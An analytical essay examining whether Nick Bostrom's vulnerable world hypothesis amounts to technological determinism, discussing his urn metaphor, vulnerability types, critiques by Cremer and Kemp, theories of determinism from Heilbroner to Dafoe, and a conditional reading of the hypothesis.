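# Is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis a Form of Technological Determinism?

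## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the charge of determinism

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that continued technological progress will eventually give humanity a capability that wrecks civilization by default. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper in the journal *Global Policy*. He thinks the only general protection for such a world would be much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them, and this conclusion has made the idea controversial. Some critics also see technological determinism in his reasoning. This is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, fixes social outcomes, or both, and scholars who study how societies make and use technology have long argued against it.

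### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's formal statement is that if people keep developing technology, capabilities "will at some point be attained" that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as well as machines.

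Bostrom illustrates the definition with an urn of balls, each representing a possible idea, discovery or invention. Research consists of drawing balls from the urn. Most of those drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since he sees no sign of particular care or wisdom in technology policy. Balls cannot be put back, because people cannot "un-invent" a technology. In terms of the urn, the hypothesis is only that it contains at least one black ball. The formal statement adds that someone will eventually draw a black ball if research continues.

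The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and he gives it these features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
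- Diverse motivations. People and states act from a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many pursue money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean the lack of an authority above states. Bostrom extends the term to include states' incomplete control over individuals. Even a well-run state does not prevent every murder, and a failure rate that societies can tolerate today could ruin them if each failure destroyed a city. Bostrom uses "stabilization" to mean changing enough of the default condition to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe.

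Bostrom's definition of "devastation" includes events short of extinction. It covers any event at least as harmful as killing 15 per cent of humanity, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of about eight billion is 1.2 billion people. Bostrom estimates that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of that was recovered within a few years. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government. He thinks that even people who distrust both would accept a good deal of them to escape a nuclear holocaust. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about human extinction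 or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but sets it aside.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

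Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Physics advances anyway, until an inventive student could work it out. So Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. University departments close, and the physicists who have lost their field speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly and tell their friends. Laboratory employees leak the secret, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently.

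In the optimistic version, governments turn to confiscation after the first cities are destroyed. They can hardly get rid of metal, so they ban glass and seize batteries. But people have hidden some, and broken panes lie everywhere, so governments use informants, raid houses and execute people on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb from the ruins.

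Physics rules this story out, but Bostrom tells it because nobody in early 1933 could have known that. He gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have the bomb, but those efforts had a scarce material to control. The thought experiment changes one fact of nature and leaves everything else to people, including who leaks, what a president can push through, and how the public reacts to a mushroom cloud. Bostrom stipulates the physical premise, but his claim that secrecy, bans and confiscation would fail is a judgment about institutions, which readers can dispute.

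### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate one type of vulnerability out of four.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. | "Easy nukes" |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. | "Safe first strike": either of two nuclear rivals could wipe out the other's arsenal in one blow, so each is afraid to wait. |
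| Type 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to devastation. | "Worse global warming": the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming. |
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its inventors cause devastation by accident. | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into strange matter. |

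Within Type 1, ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single point of release, Bostrom expects civilization would fall within a few years.

Type 0 requires bad luck in a strict sense, and nuclear history shows how hard it is to separate luck from other causes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. A similar error in the earlier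 calculation could have ended life on Earth. Bostrom hesitates to call even that a Type-0 case, because if the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1 per cent risk, they might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. The cause would then have been rivalry between states, as in Type 2a.

Both Type-2 cases depend on incentives that would move ordinary people and governments, so the hypothesis is about such incentives as much as it is about madmen with destructive technology.

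### Routes to stabilization

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance.

Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic. He uses the word "technology" so broadly that a halt would end nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he thinks success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does support narrower restraint, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, since cheaper enrichment would make nuclear weapons easier to build. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. He remarks that this principle is compatible with "plausible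 forms of technological determinism", because even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the timing and order still matter. But a better order gives no lasting protection where destruction has a permanent advantage over defence.

Changing motives does little against Type 1, where a single willing person may be enough to cause disaster. For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines a private act that saves each person who takes it a fraction of annual income, but that causes civilization to collapse if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might already tempt half of humanity. If a dramatic rise in altruism doubled the tempting amount from 1 to 2 per cent, only the scenarios in which the saving lies between those two figures would become safe. Any larger saving would still bring disaster. Changing motives has better prospects against Type 2a, where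 the attitudes of a few governments can decide the outcome. The possibility of a safe first strike would frighten people much less if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom relies mainly on policing and global governance because together they would work against most vulnerabilities, including unforeseen ones. He describes an extreme case of policing, a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

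Domestic surveillance does nothing about a government that has reason to strike first, so Type 2a calls for governance above the level of states. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), an *Aeon* essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe this as a world order with one decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states. Some dangers require both surveillance and global governance. If one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would put all the others at risk. Bostrom and van der Merwe also doubt that the world can wait until a black ball is discovered, because treaties and surveillance systems take years to build and a dangerous finding could spread in days.

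### What Bostrom disclaims

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but writes that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Its truth would not mean that civilization is doomed, because stabilization would remain possible in principle. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He warns that either could entrench a despot, and that a captured world government might end political progress. He argues only that the hypothesis provides one additional reason in favour of both, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that it is true.

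Cremer and Kemp (2021) do not take the disclaimers at face value in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction and global catastrophe. They see a readiness in Bostrom's paper to justify measures that people would normally find unconscionable. They point out that he published it in a policy journal rather than a philosophical one, then presented the argument on a podcast, in *Aeon* and in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. This is fair evidence that he wanted the idea to influence policy, but it has little bearing on whether the hypothesis is deterministic, which depends on its claims about technology and society.

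### The charge

Technological determinism combines two ideas, which the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) distinguish in *Introductory essay*. The first, a theory of technology, is that technology changes independently of society, following science or a logic of its own. The second, a theory of society, is that these changes cause social changes.

Social shaping is the rival view that interests, institutions and culture influence which technologies people build, in what form and with what effects. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that technology affects how people live together but deny that it acts on society from outside. They also think this mistake is politically harmful, because people who believe that technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it and forget to ask how to direct it.

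The charge of determinism against Bostrom is that he treats technology as fate, neglects how society shapes it, and has no precedent for the disaster he describes. Cremer and Kemp make the first criticism of the "techno-utopian approach", a school of thought in which they include his work. They argue that its members often appear to assume that hazards arise from "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress". Their example is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, according to which humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless development effectively ceases. They think that, as a result, people in the field often disregard the option of not building a technology at all.

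Cremer and Kemp see the neglect of social shaping as a fault of method. They argue that researchers in this tradition catalogue hazards and pay less attention to the political and economic forces that produce them, or to ways of reducing people's exposure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of two scenarios of AI catastrophe, both of which depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The objection only partly fits Bostrom, because much of his typology concerns incentives and failures of cooperation. It is stronger against his starting point, a default condition that stays the same while the technology advances.

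Bostrom concedes that no human civilization appears to have been destroyed by its own inventions. His nearest cases are the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, whom Europeans overwhelmed with inventions made elsewhere, and local collapses such as that of Easter Island, whose people may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. Cremer and Kemp object more generally that the field often ranks speculative dangers above those for which far more data exist. Defenders reply to all of this that the hypothesis is a conditional claim about what the space of possible technologies may contain, and that a person can accept it without believing that technology develops outside human control or that the disaster will ever come.

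## Which kind of technological determinism the hypothesis assumes

Cremer and Kemp make the fullest statement of the determinism charge in less than two pages of *Democratising Risk*. They argue that researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) often work with an "exogenous threat model", treating dangerous technologies as if they reached society from outside, the way an asteroid would. Such a researcher might estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill without asking who funds the work on it or what the funders hope to gain.

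Some people hold this position because they believe that technology advances by itself. Others believe that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies, a view that Cremer and Kemp consider more sophisticated. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, doubt that trying to control technology is worthwhile. Cremer and Kemp think these differences matter little, because all three groups end up disregarding the option of giving up a technology. That is a reasonable criticism of research priorities, but it makes "determinism" a very broad term. Someone who expects a ban to fail because industry will lobby against it holds a view about politics, which someone who believes that society shapes technology could easily share.

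Cremer and Kemp also find it unclear whether the determinism is descriptive or prescriptive. Researchers may believe that nobody can control technology, or they may want progress to continue because they hope humanity will reach "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp lean towards the prescriptive reading, because the field is willing to stop dangerous biological research but rarely proposes to stop work on AI. Bans might be easier in biology, but Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing argument that they are. They suspect the field treats the two differently because advanced AI is central to the future researchers hope for, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. A description can also work as a prescription once people accept it, since people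 who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to oppose it. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable.

Bostrom's paper is only one of the texts Cremer and Kemp criticize. They define the "techno-utopian approach" by three beliefs: that humanity should explore posthuman forms of life, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that people should often decide what to do now based on effects on the far future. They call the approach an ideal type, a simplified model whose real examples differ in detail, just as people speak of capitalism although capitalist countries vary. When they republished their paper in 2024, they still listed "an apparent commitment to technological determinism" among the approach's faults.

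This is a fair way to describe a school of thought, but it cannot show what one author assumed in one paper. Cremer and Kemp concede this in a note, where they limit their criticisms to the elements of the approach that a given publication relies on. The vulnerable world paper relies very little on the three beliefs, because a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would matter even to someone with no interest in posthumans or the far future.

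### What Bostrom wrote about stopping technology

Cremer and Kemp do cite Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world paper directly on one point. They write that existential risk scholars usually consider it infeasible or "outright impossible" to stop dangerous developments, and they cite the paper for "outright impossible". They also use that phrase earlier, in a list of reasons that key texts give against regulating or stopping progress, where their notes cite books by Martin Rees and Toby Ord and a 2013 article by Bostrom.

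In the 2019 paper, Bostrom calls a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising" and "hardly realistic", but he adds that "limited curtailments of inventive activities" may still be a good idea. He says nobody should work on bioweapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let single individuals alter the climate. He also says people should think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell synthesis as a service so that customers don't need their own machines. He would ideally like to see "technological regress" in uranium enrichment, but he doubts this is achievable.

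Later in their paper, Cremer and Kemp quote "hardly realistic" correctly from the *Aeon* essay, but they apply it to discontinuing "certain technological developments". In the 2019 paper, Bostrom applies the phrase to ending nearly all invention. Their version turns his doubt about stopping nearly all invention into doubt about stopping any particular technology. These positions are very different, since most people who support a ban on chemical weapons would also call a ban on all invention unrealistic.

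Part of the complaint still holds after the correction. Bostrom spends about a page on restricting technology and several on policing and global governance, and he expects targeted restrictions to protect against only some black balls. Description and prescription are also easier to separate in his case than in the field as a whole, because he gives one reason of each kind against a general halt. He doubts that a halt could happen, which is a descriptive claim, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe, which is a value judgment and the only place where the techno-utopian ideal clearly enters the argument. A reader who would be content with a world that stopped inventing can reject the value judgment and still agree that a halt is unlikely.

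### Views that share the name

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about determinism to Karl Marx, who linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the question for historians of technology in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He examined Marx's remark by asking whether technologies have to arrive in a fixed order and whether they impose a particular kind of society.

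Heilbroner thought that technologies appear in a nearly fixed order. A society had to pass through the age of the hand-mill before it could reach the steam-mill, and through the age of electricity before it could reach nuclear power. As evidence, he pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, that technology almost always advances by small steps, and that people can often predict what engineers will achieve next. He explained the order by arguing that an invention requires both existing knowledge and the industrial skill to make the parts. For example, nobody could build an industrial steam engine until there was a metalworking industry with at least rudimentary machine tools.

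Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. A steam-mill needs a different workforce and a different kind of supervision from a hand-mill, so the machine does affect how work is organised, but he accepted that social conditions also influence which machines people develop. Cremer and Kemp give an example that supports this point. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where they found a large and desperate population to employ. The example does not affect Heilbroner's claim about order, since engineers had already invented the steam engine.

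Heilbroner concluded by limiting determinism to a historical period in which societies have unleashed technical change but have only rudimentary means to control or guide it. That period closely resembles Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Both think technology has great power over society while the institutions for directing it are weak, and both allow that stronger institutions would change this.

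The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), complained that scholars used one term for three kinds of account:

- Norm-based accounts, in which a society stops debating its values and lets efficiency or productivity decide which technologies to pursue.
- Nomological accounts, in which the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave only one possible course of social change.
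- Unintended consequences accounts, in which technology partly escapes control because even careful people cannot foresee its effects.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account is technological determinism. In a norm-based account, the cause is culture, so the account is not technological. Unforeseen consequences show only that the future is hard to predict, so an account based on them is not deterministic.

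By this standard Bostrom is not a determinist, because the same black ball can lead either to devastation or to a stabilized world. But he does offer the two accounts that Bimber would exclude. In a note on scientific secrecy, he describes an ethos in which "every ball must be extracted from the urn as quickly as possible" and scientists earn credit by contributing to this. This is a norm-based account, since he blames the culture and incentives of science. His Type-0 vulnerability, in which an unforeseen danger destroys the inventors, is an extreme case of unintended consequences.

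Bimber took his third category largely from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner used the title phrase for all the ways in which people have thought technology to be out of human control. He did not think that machines have wills of their own. People can lose control of technology through "drift", when many people innovate for their own limited purposes and the combined result is something nobody chose. They can also lose control through "reverse adaptation", when they adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have.

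The historian Thomas Hughes thought that a technology shapes society more as it ages, an idea he called technological momentum and developed in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. During the First World War the company BASF expanded its high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. After the war it needed a new use for its trained engineers and expensive equipment, so it turned to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By 1933 its successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it welcomed an agreement with Hitler's government that guaranteed a market. Hughes later generalized that society can easily shape a young technical system, but that a large old one, with its buildings, specialists and vested interests, does more to shape society.

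The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the vulnerable world paper, objects in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another. He applies it to a family of claims that give relatively more weight to technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Both come in degrees, so an author can be more or less determinist. Dafoe also thinks that determinists and their opponents can both be right, at different scales. A close study of one invention will find disputes, accidents and alternatives that nearly succeeded, while a comparison over centuries may find different societies reaching similar outcomes. He proposes military-economic selection as a mechanism for this convergence, in which rivals who decline a powerful technology lose ground to those who adopt it.

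### Three claims to test

The disagreements among these writers that matter for Bostrom concern three claims:

- Fixed invention: people's choices and institutions make no difference to what humanity eventually invents.
- Fixed effects: a technology has the same effects in whatever society it appears.
- No steering: nobody, alone or together with others, can direct technological development.

A person can accept one of these and reject the rest. Winner's drift involves little or no steering, but invention could still have taken a different path. Someone certain that humanity will one day build every possible machine may still think governments can decide which comes first.

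Fixed invention needs dividing further, because Bostrom takes a different attitude to it depending on its strength.

| Claim | Bostrom's attitude | Passage in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed invention, weak form: if development continues, people will at some point reach at least one set of capabilities that could devastate civilization | Needs it | Capabilities "will at some point be attained" |
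| Fixed invention, strong form: people will eventually build everything that can be built | Tolerates it | The remark about "plausible forms of technological determinism" |
| Fixed order: inventions can arrive in only one sequence | Denies it by implication | The advice to develop protective technologies first |
| Fixed effects | Denies it | The exception for a world that leaves the default condition |
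| No steering | Denies it | The advice to slow or avoid particular technologies |

### Fixed effects

Bostrom exempts from the hypothesis a world that has sufficiently left the default condition, so the same capability could destroy a weakly governed world but not a strongly governed one. His definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b also make the outcome depend on society, since each refers to what happens in the default condition. Bostrom argues that timing matters because it affects "what sociopolitical context the technology is born into", which would be irrelevant if a technology had the same effects in every society.

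Two details in the paper suggest instead that a technology's effects are fixed. First, Bostrom introduces the black ball as a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. "Invariably" would imply fixed effects, but he leaves the word out of the formal statement. Second, his definition of Type 0 does not mention the default condition. He calls this kind of accident "technology-fated" and stipulates that the people responsible would go ahead even if they were perfectly able to coordinate, so the global governance he recommends might not save them. But even here the outcome depends on social habits. In a note, he describes the people who cause a Type-0 disaster as "normally responsible" and says that they proceed after an ordinary amount of scrutiny, so a society that applied extraordinary scrutiny might not proceed.

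A critic could answer that Bostrom concedes very little by exempting a better-governed world, because no such world has ever existed. He says that leaving the default condition would take "historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or governance, and the world he expects a black ball to ruin includes democracies and dictatorships, rich countries and poor ones. This is a good objection, and it shows that he believes in nearly fixed effects across a very wide range of societies, but only for black balls. Marx's remark about mills expresses a view of technology in general, whereas Bostrom needs only one technology whose effects are hard to avoid. The world could still be vulnerable even if the effects of telephones, cars and almost everything else varied widely between societies.

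Bostrom's remedy involves a milder kind of determinism. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argued that some technologies require a particular political order. He thought the atomic bomb is so lethal that any society which has it must keep it under a strict central chain of command. Bostrom similarly infers from the properties of easy nukes what institutions a society would need to survive them. In his argument, the weapon shapes social order by eliminating every society that lacks intensive policing, rather than by producing its own kind of society, as Marx thought the mill did. This still ties social order closely to technology.

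How much political change survival requires depends on the black ball. Bostrom thinks that if only specialists could use a new biological weapon at first, screening the staff of certain laboratories could gain valuable time. He also allows that a vulnerability can close when someone invents an affordable defence, in which case any political change could be temporary. He connects survival to policing and global governance most firmly when he seeks general protection against black balls that nobody has yet identified.

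### No steering

Much of Bostrom's advice would be pointless if nobody could influence how technology develops. He tells researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators who care about long-term outcomes that differential technological development is difficult but that "it is worth making the attempt". In a note he discusses the familiar excuse that if one scientist does not develop a technology, somebody else will. He replies that each scientist has at least some effect on when a discovery is made. If the work made no difference to the date, it would waste time and resources, and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology creates a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

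The reply works better as a point about society than as a description of scientists' motives. Beating a rival by one week may make a researcher's career, although the public gains almost nothing. Such rewards help explain why people join races they believe they cannot influence.

Cremer and Kemp are sceptical of differential technological development. They ask how anyone could know, years or decades ahead, which of several unbuilt technologies will prove dangerous, and why governments should find it easier to adjust the pace of many interlinked technologies than to ban one outright. These are serious questions about the policy, but they fit badly with the charge that its supporters think technology is beyond control, since the policy requires finer control than a ban does. Cremer and Kemp reply that in practice the policy looks identical to determinism, because its supporters assume that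 the dangerous technology will come and discuss only what should be developed before it. That is true of some black balls in Bostrom's account, but not of bioweapons or laser enrichment, which he wants people to leave alone.

Bostrom does not think steering technology is easy. He cites David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is evident, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma resembles Hughes's account of momentum, and both imply that people can steer a technology for a while.

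Bostrom comes closest to Winner's idea of drift when he writes about surveillance. He imagines that monitoring could become cheaper and more convenient until society is "just one more turn of the screw" away from the High-tech Panopticon, without anyone having decided to build it. He also thinks that states' ability to monitor their citizens is growing faster than global governance, and he attributes this growth to advances in surveillance technology. Here technology drives social change, but Bostrom presents drift as one of two possibilities. The other is that frightened governments build the system deliberately in a crash programme. The vulnerable world hypothesis does not depend on either.

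### Fixed invention

Bostrom calls differential technological development compatible with "plausible" forms of technological determinism. Those forms cannot include the idea that inventions can arrive in only one order, a view Heilbroner came close to stating, because then nobody could develop the protective ones first.

Bostrom accepts a looser kind of order. He suggests that the urn must be highly tubular, because people have to draw certain balls before they can reach others, and a society with both jet planes and flint axes is unlikely. These constraints still leave room for choice. Suppose that a protective technology requires one earlier invention and a dangerous technology requires a different one. The four inventions can then arrive in six orders, and in three of them the protective technology comes before the dangerous one. Policy can influence which order occurs, which it could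 not do if only one sequence were possible.

Whether Bostrom accepts the strong form of fixed invention is less clear. He introduces it with "even if it were ordained", which doesn't commit him to it. His earlier description of the urn comes closer to accepting it, because he says that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". He could infer this from the completion conjecture, which he proposed in other work, but the formal hypothesis doesn't require that conjecture, because humanity could build a technology that ruins it while leaving many other possible technologies unbuilt forever.

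Bostrom's hypothesis needs the weak form. When he writes that devastating capabilities "will at some point be attained", he predicts that people who keep inventing will not avoid the dangerous possibilities forever. If he had written only that such capabilities are possible, the hypothesis would have been about nature and would have implied nothing about what people will do. His prediction is modest, since he doesn't specify a technology, inventor or date. Given Dafoe's point about scale, much of the evidence for social shaping therefore doesn't count against it. A historian may show that a particular machine could easily have taken another form, but several different forms could all lead to the same dangerous capability a century later.

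In a note about keeping secrets, Bostrom gives an argument that also makes the prediction plausible. When many actors each have some independent probability of doing a thing, the probability that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows. For n actors who each have probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each of 100 laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of building a dangerous device, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. With 500 laboratories, it is over 99 per cent. The near-certainty comes from the number of independent laboratories and does not depend on technology having a logic of its own. An effective treaty would lower each laboratory's chance and make their decisions depend on one another, so the calculation would no longer hold.

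The same arithmetic applies over time. If the world as a whole has a 1 per cent chance each year of acquiring the device, it will almost certainly have it within 500 years. Halving the annual chance doubles the expected wait but does not prevent the outcome. If the annual chance keeps falling, however, the world may never acquire the device. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent during the first century and improving institutions halve it in every century after that. The world then has about a 13 per cent chance of never acquiring the device, however long research continues. The claim that people "will" attain it therefore assumes that caution does not improve so steadily. Bostrom mentions a possible long-term trend towards a civilization better able to handle black balls, but he presents it as a reason for delay and does not consider that such a civilization might never draw one.

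Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the prediction also covers a well-governed world. The "unless" in the formal statement may qualify only the devastation, in which case a world with strong global institutions would still acquire the dangerous capabilities but survive them. Or it may qualify the whole prediction, in which case such a world might never acquire them. Bostrom's call for global institutions that can "regulate development races" favours the second reading, because institutions with that power could also decide that nobody should develop a dangerous technology.

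## Reading the hypothesis as a conditional claim

The strongest defence against the charge of determinism is that Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis is conditional. He claims that if technological development continues and civilization does not sufficiently leave the semi-anarchic default condition, then civilization's devastation will at some point become extremely likely. A person can make this claim without predicting that its conditions will be met. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably have a heart attack if he keeps smoking and refuses treatment is not predicting that the patient will do either, and usually hopes that he won't.

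A person can therefore accept the hypothesis and still be fairly optimistic. Suppose devastation is 95 per cent likely if people keep inventing and the world order stays as it is. If the chance of both conditions holding is 30 per cent, the chance of devastation by this route is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5 per cent. Someone who expected governments to build strong global institutions soon would put it lower still.

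The word "vulnerable" suggests reading this "if" as a claim about what would happen. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the world is vulnerable if continued invention under the present order would very probably lead to devastation, even if people change course in time. This "if" can't be the one in elementary logic, where a conditional counts as true whenever its if-clause is false. On that reading, an asteroid that ended all research next year would make the hypothesis true, whatever technologies were possible.

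Catherine Brewer's Effective Altruism Forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2022) deliberately drops the if-clauses. It restates the hypothesis as the claim that the information and means to cause a global catastrophe are sufficiently available and that somebody wants to cause one. Brewer notes that Bostrom would not commit to this. She also objects that it isn't clear that people must assume technological development will continue. This is a good objection to anyone who argues for worldwide surveillance directly from the hypothesis, because that argument requires a forecast that development will continue. It does not count against Bostrom's hypothesis itself, in which continued development is only a condition.

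The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, calls the condition that technological development continues "intrinsically ambiguous" and concludes that the implication is, strictly speaking, invalid. He thinks Bostrom pictures invention as an essentially random process and so builds a kind of anarchy into the premise. Ćirković would rather map the possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. If governments did this while all other research went ahead at full speed, it would be unclear whether technological development had "continued" in Bostrom's sense.

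Bostrom could answer that steering on such a scale requires global governance that the world now lacks, so a world that managed it would have left the default condition. That answer works for a worldwide ban but not for the milder steering that funders, professional bodies and national regulators already do. The hypothesis implies that this milder steering will eventually fail, which is where it conflicts most directly with the idea of social shaping.

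### Facts that no society chose

Bostrom's hypothesis could be conditional and still be determinist. For example, someone who thinks that steam-mills produce industrial capitalism wherever people build them could say that if a society builds steam-mills, it will become capitalist. Whether a conditional claim is determinist depends on the reason for expecting the result, and Bostrom's defenders can point to facts of nature instead of a logic of technology.

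Physics, not any government, company or culture, determines how much plutonium or enriched uranium an atomic bomb requires, and people would have been equally unable to change the requirements if physics had allowed Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives figures that show how much depends on the material. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, about as much energy as $50,000 of electricity at wholesale prices. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Yet the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion, so energy prices cannot explain why a first bomb is so expensive. Nielsen considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to produce the plutonium compound a crude bomb would need, and that states control its distribution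 by treaty.

According to the argument from nature, natural facts partly determine how much damage a device can do and how hard it is to make, and no society chooses those facts. So even a society with great influence over what it builds has no guarantee that everything it could build is harmless.

People may also have little idea of what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, yet he said the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But a chemist with a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight.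 Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would feed itself and spread. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it is right, these people live in a vulnerable world, and their ignorance of this protects them.

Some people object that if such easy disasters were possible, one would already have happened by chance. Physicists have argued this about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen finds the argument reasonable in some respects, but he points out that water molecules can form so many arrangements that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water well could search for the dangerous ones directly. His answer makes the danger more credible, but it also makes human purposes more important, because if dangerous technologies come from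 directed searches, what people want to find affects what they find, as scholars of social shaping would expect.

Nielsen gives a further reason not to overstate the argument. His "recipes for ruin" are simple, easily executed procedures that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage. He once thought their existence depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology, but he now considers this too simple. For example, whether a new virus can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it, which is partly an accident of biological history. Nobody chose that history, so it still supports the defence, but people do choose how widely to vaccinate. Nielsen himself observes that fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws.

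The argument from nature shows that social shaping cannot guarantee safety. MacKenzie and Wajcman could accept this, since they deny only that technology acts on society from outside and don't need to assume that nature is benign. The argument also doesn't show that a black ball exists, and in the case its defenders rely on most, the physical facts turned out to protect people.

### From possible to attained

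Bostrom presents his formal statement as a more precise version of the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. But the urn could contain a black ball that no one ever draws.

Suppose an explorer walks through an endless network of tunnels that forks in two at every junction, and she never turns back. After 30 junctions, she could be in any of 2³⁰ places, which is more than a billion. If every place reached by turning left at the first junction is deadly, half of the network would kill her, but she can avoid all of it by turning right. The number of deadly places matters less than where they are. If only two places were deadly, but they lay just past the first junction, one on each side, she would have to enter one of them.

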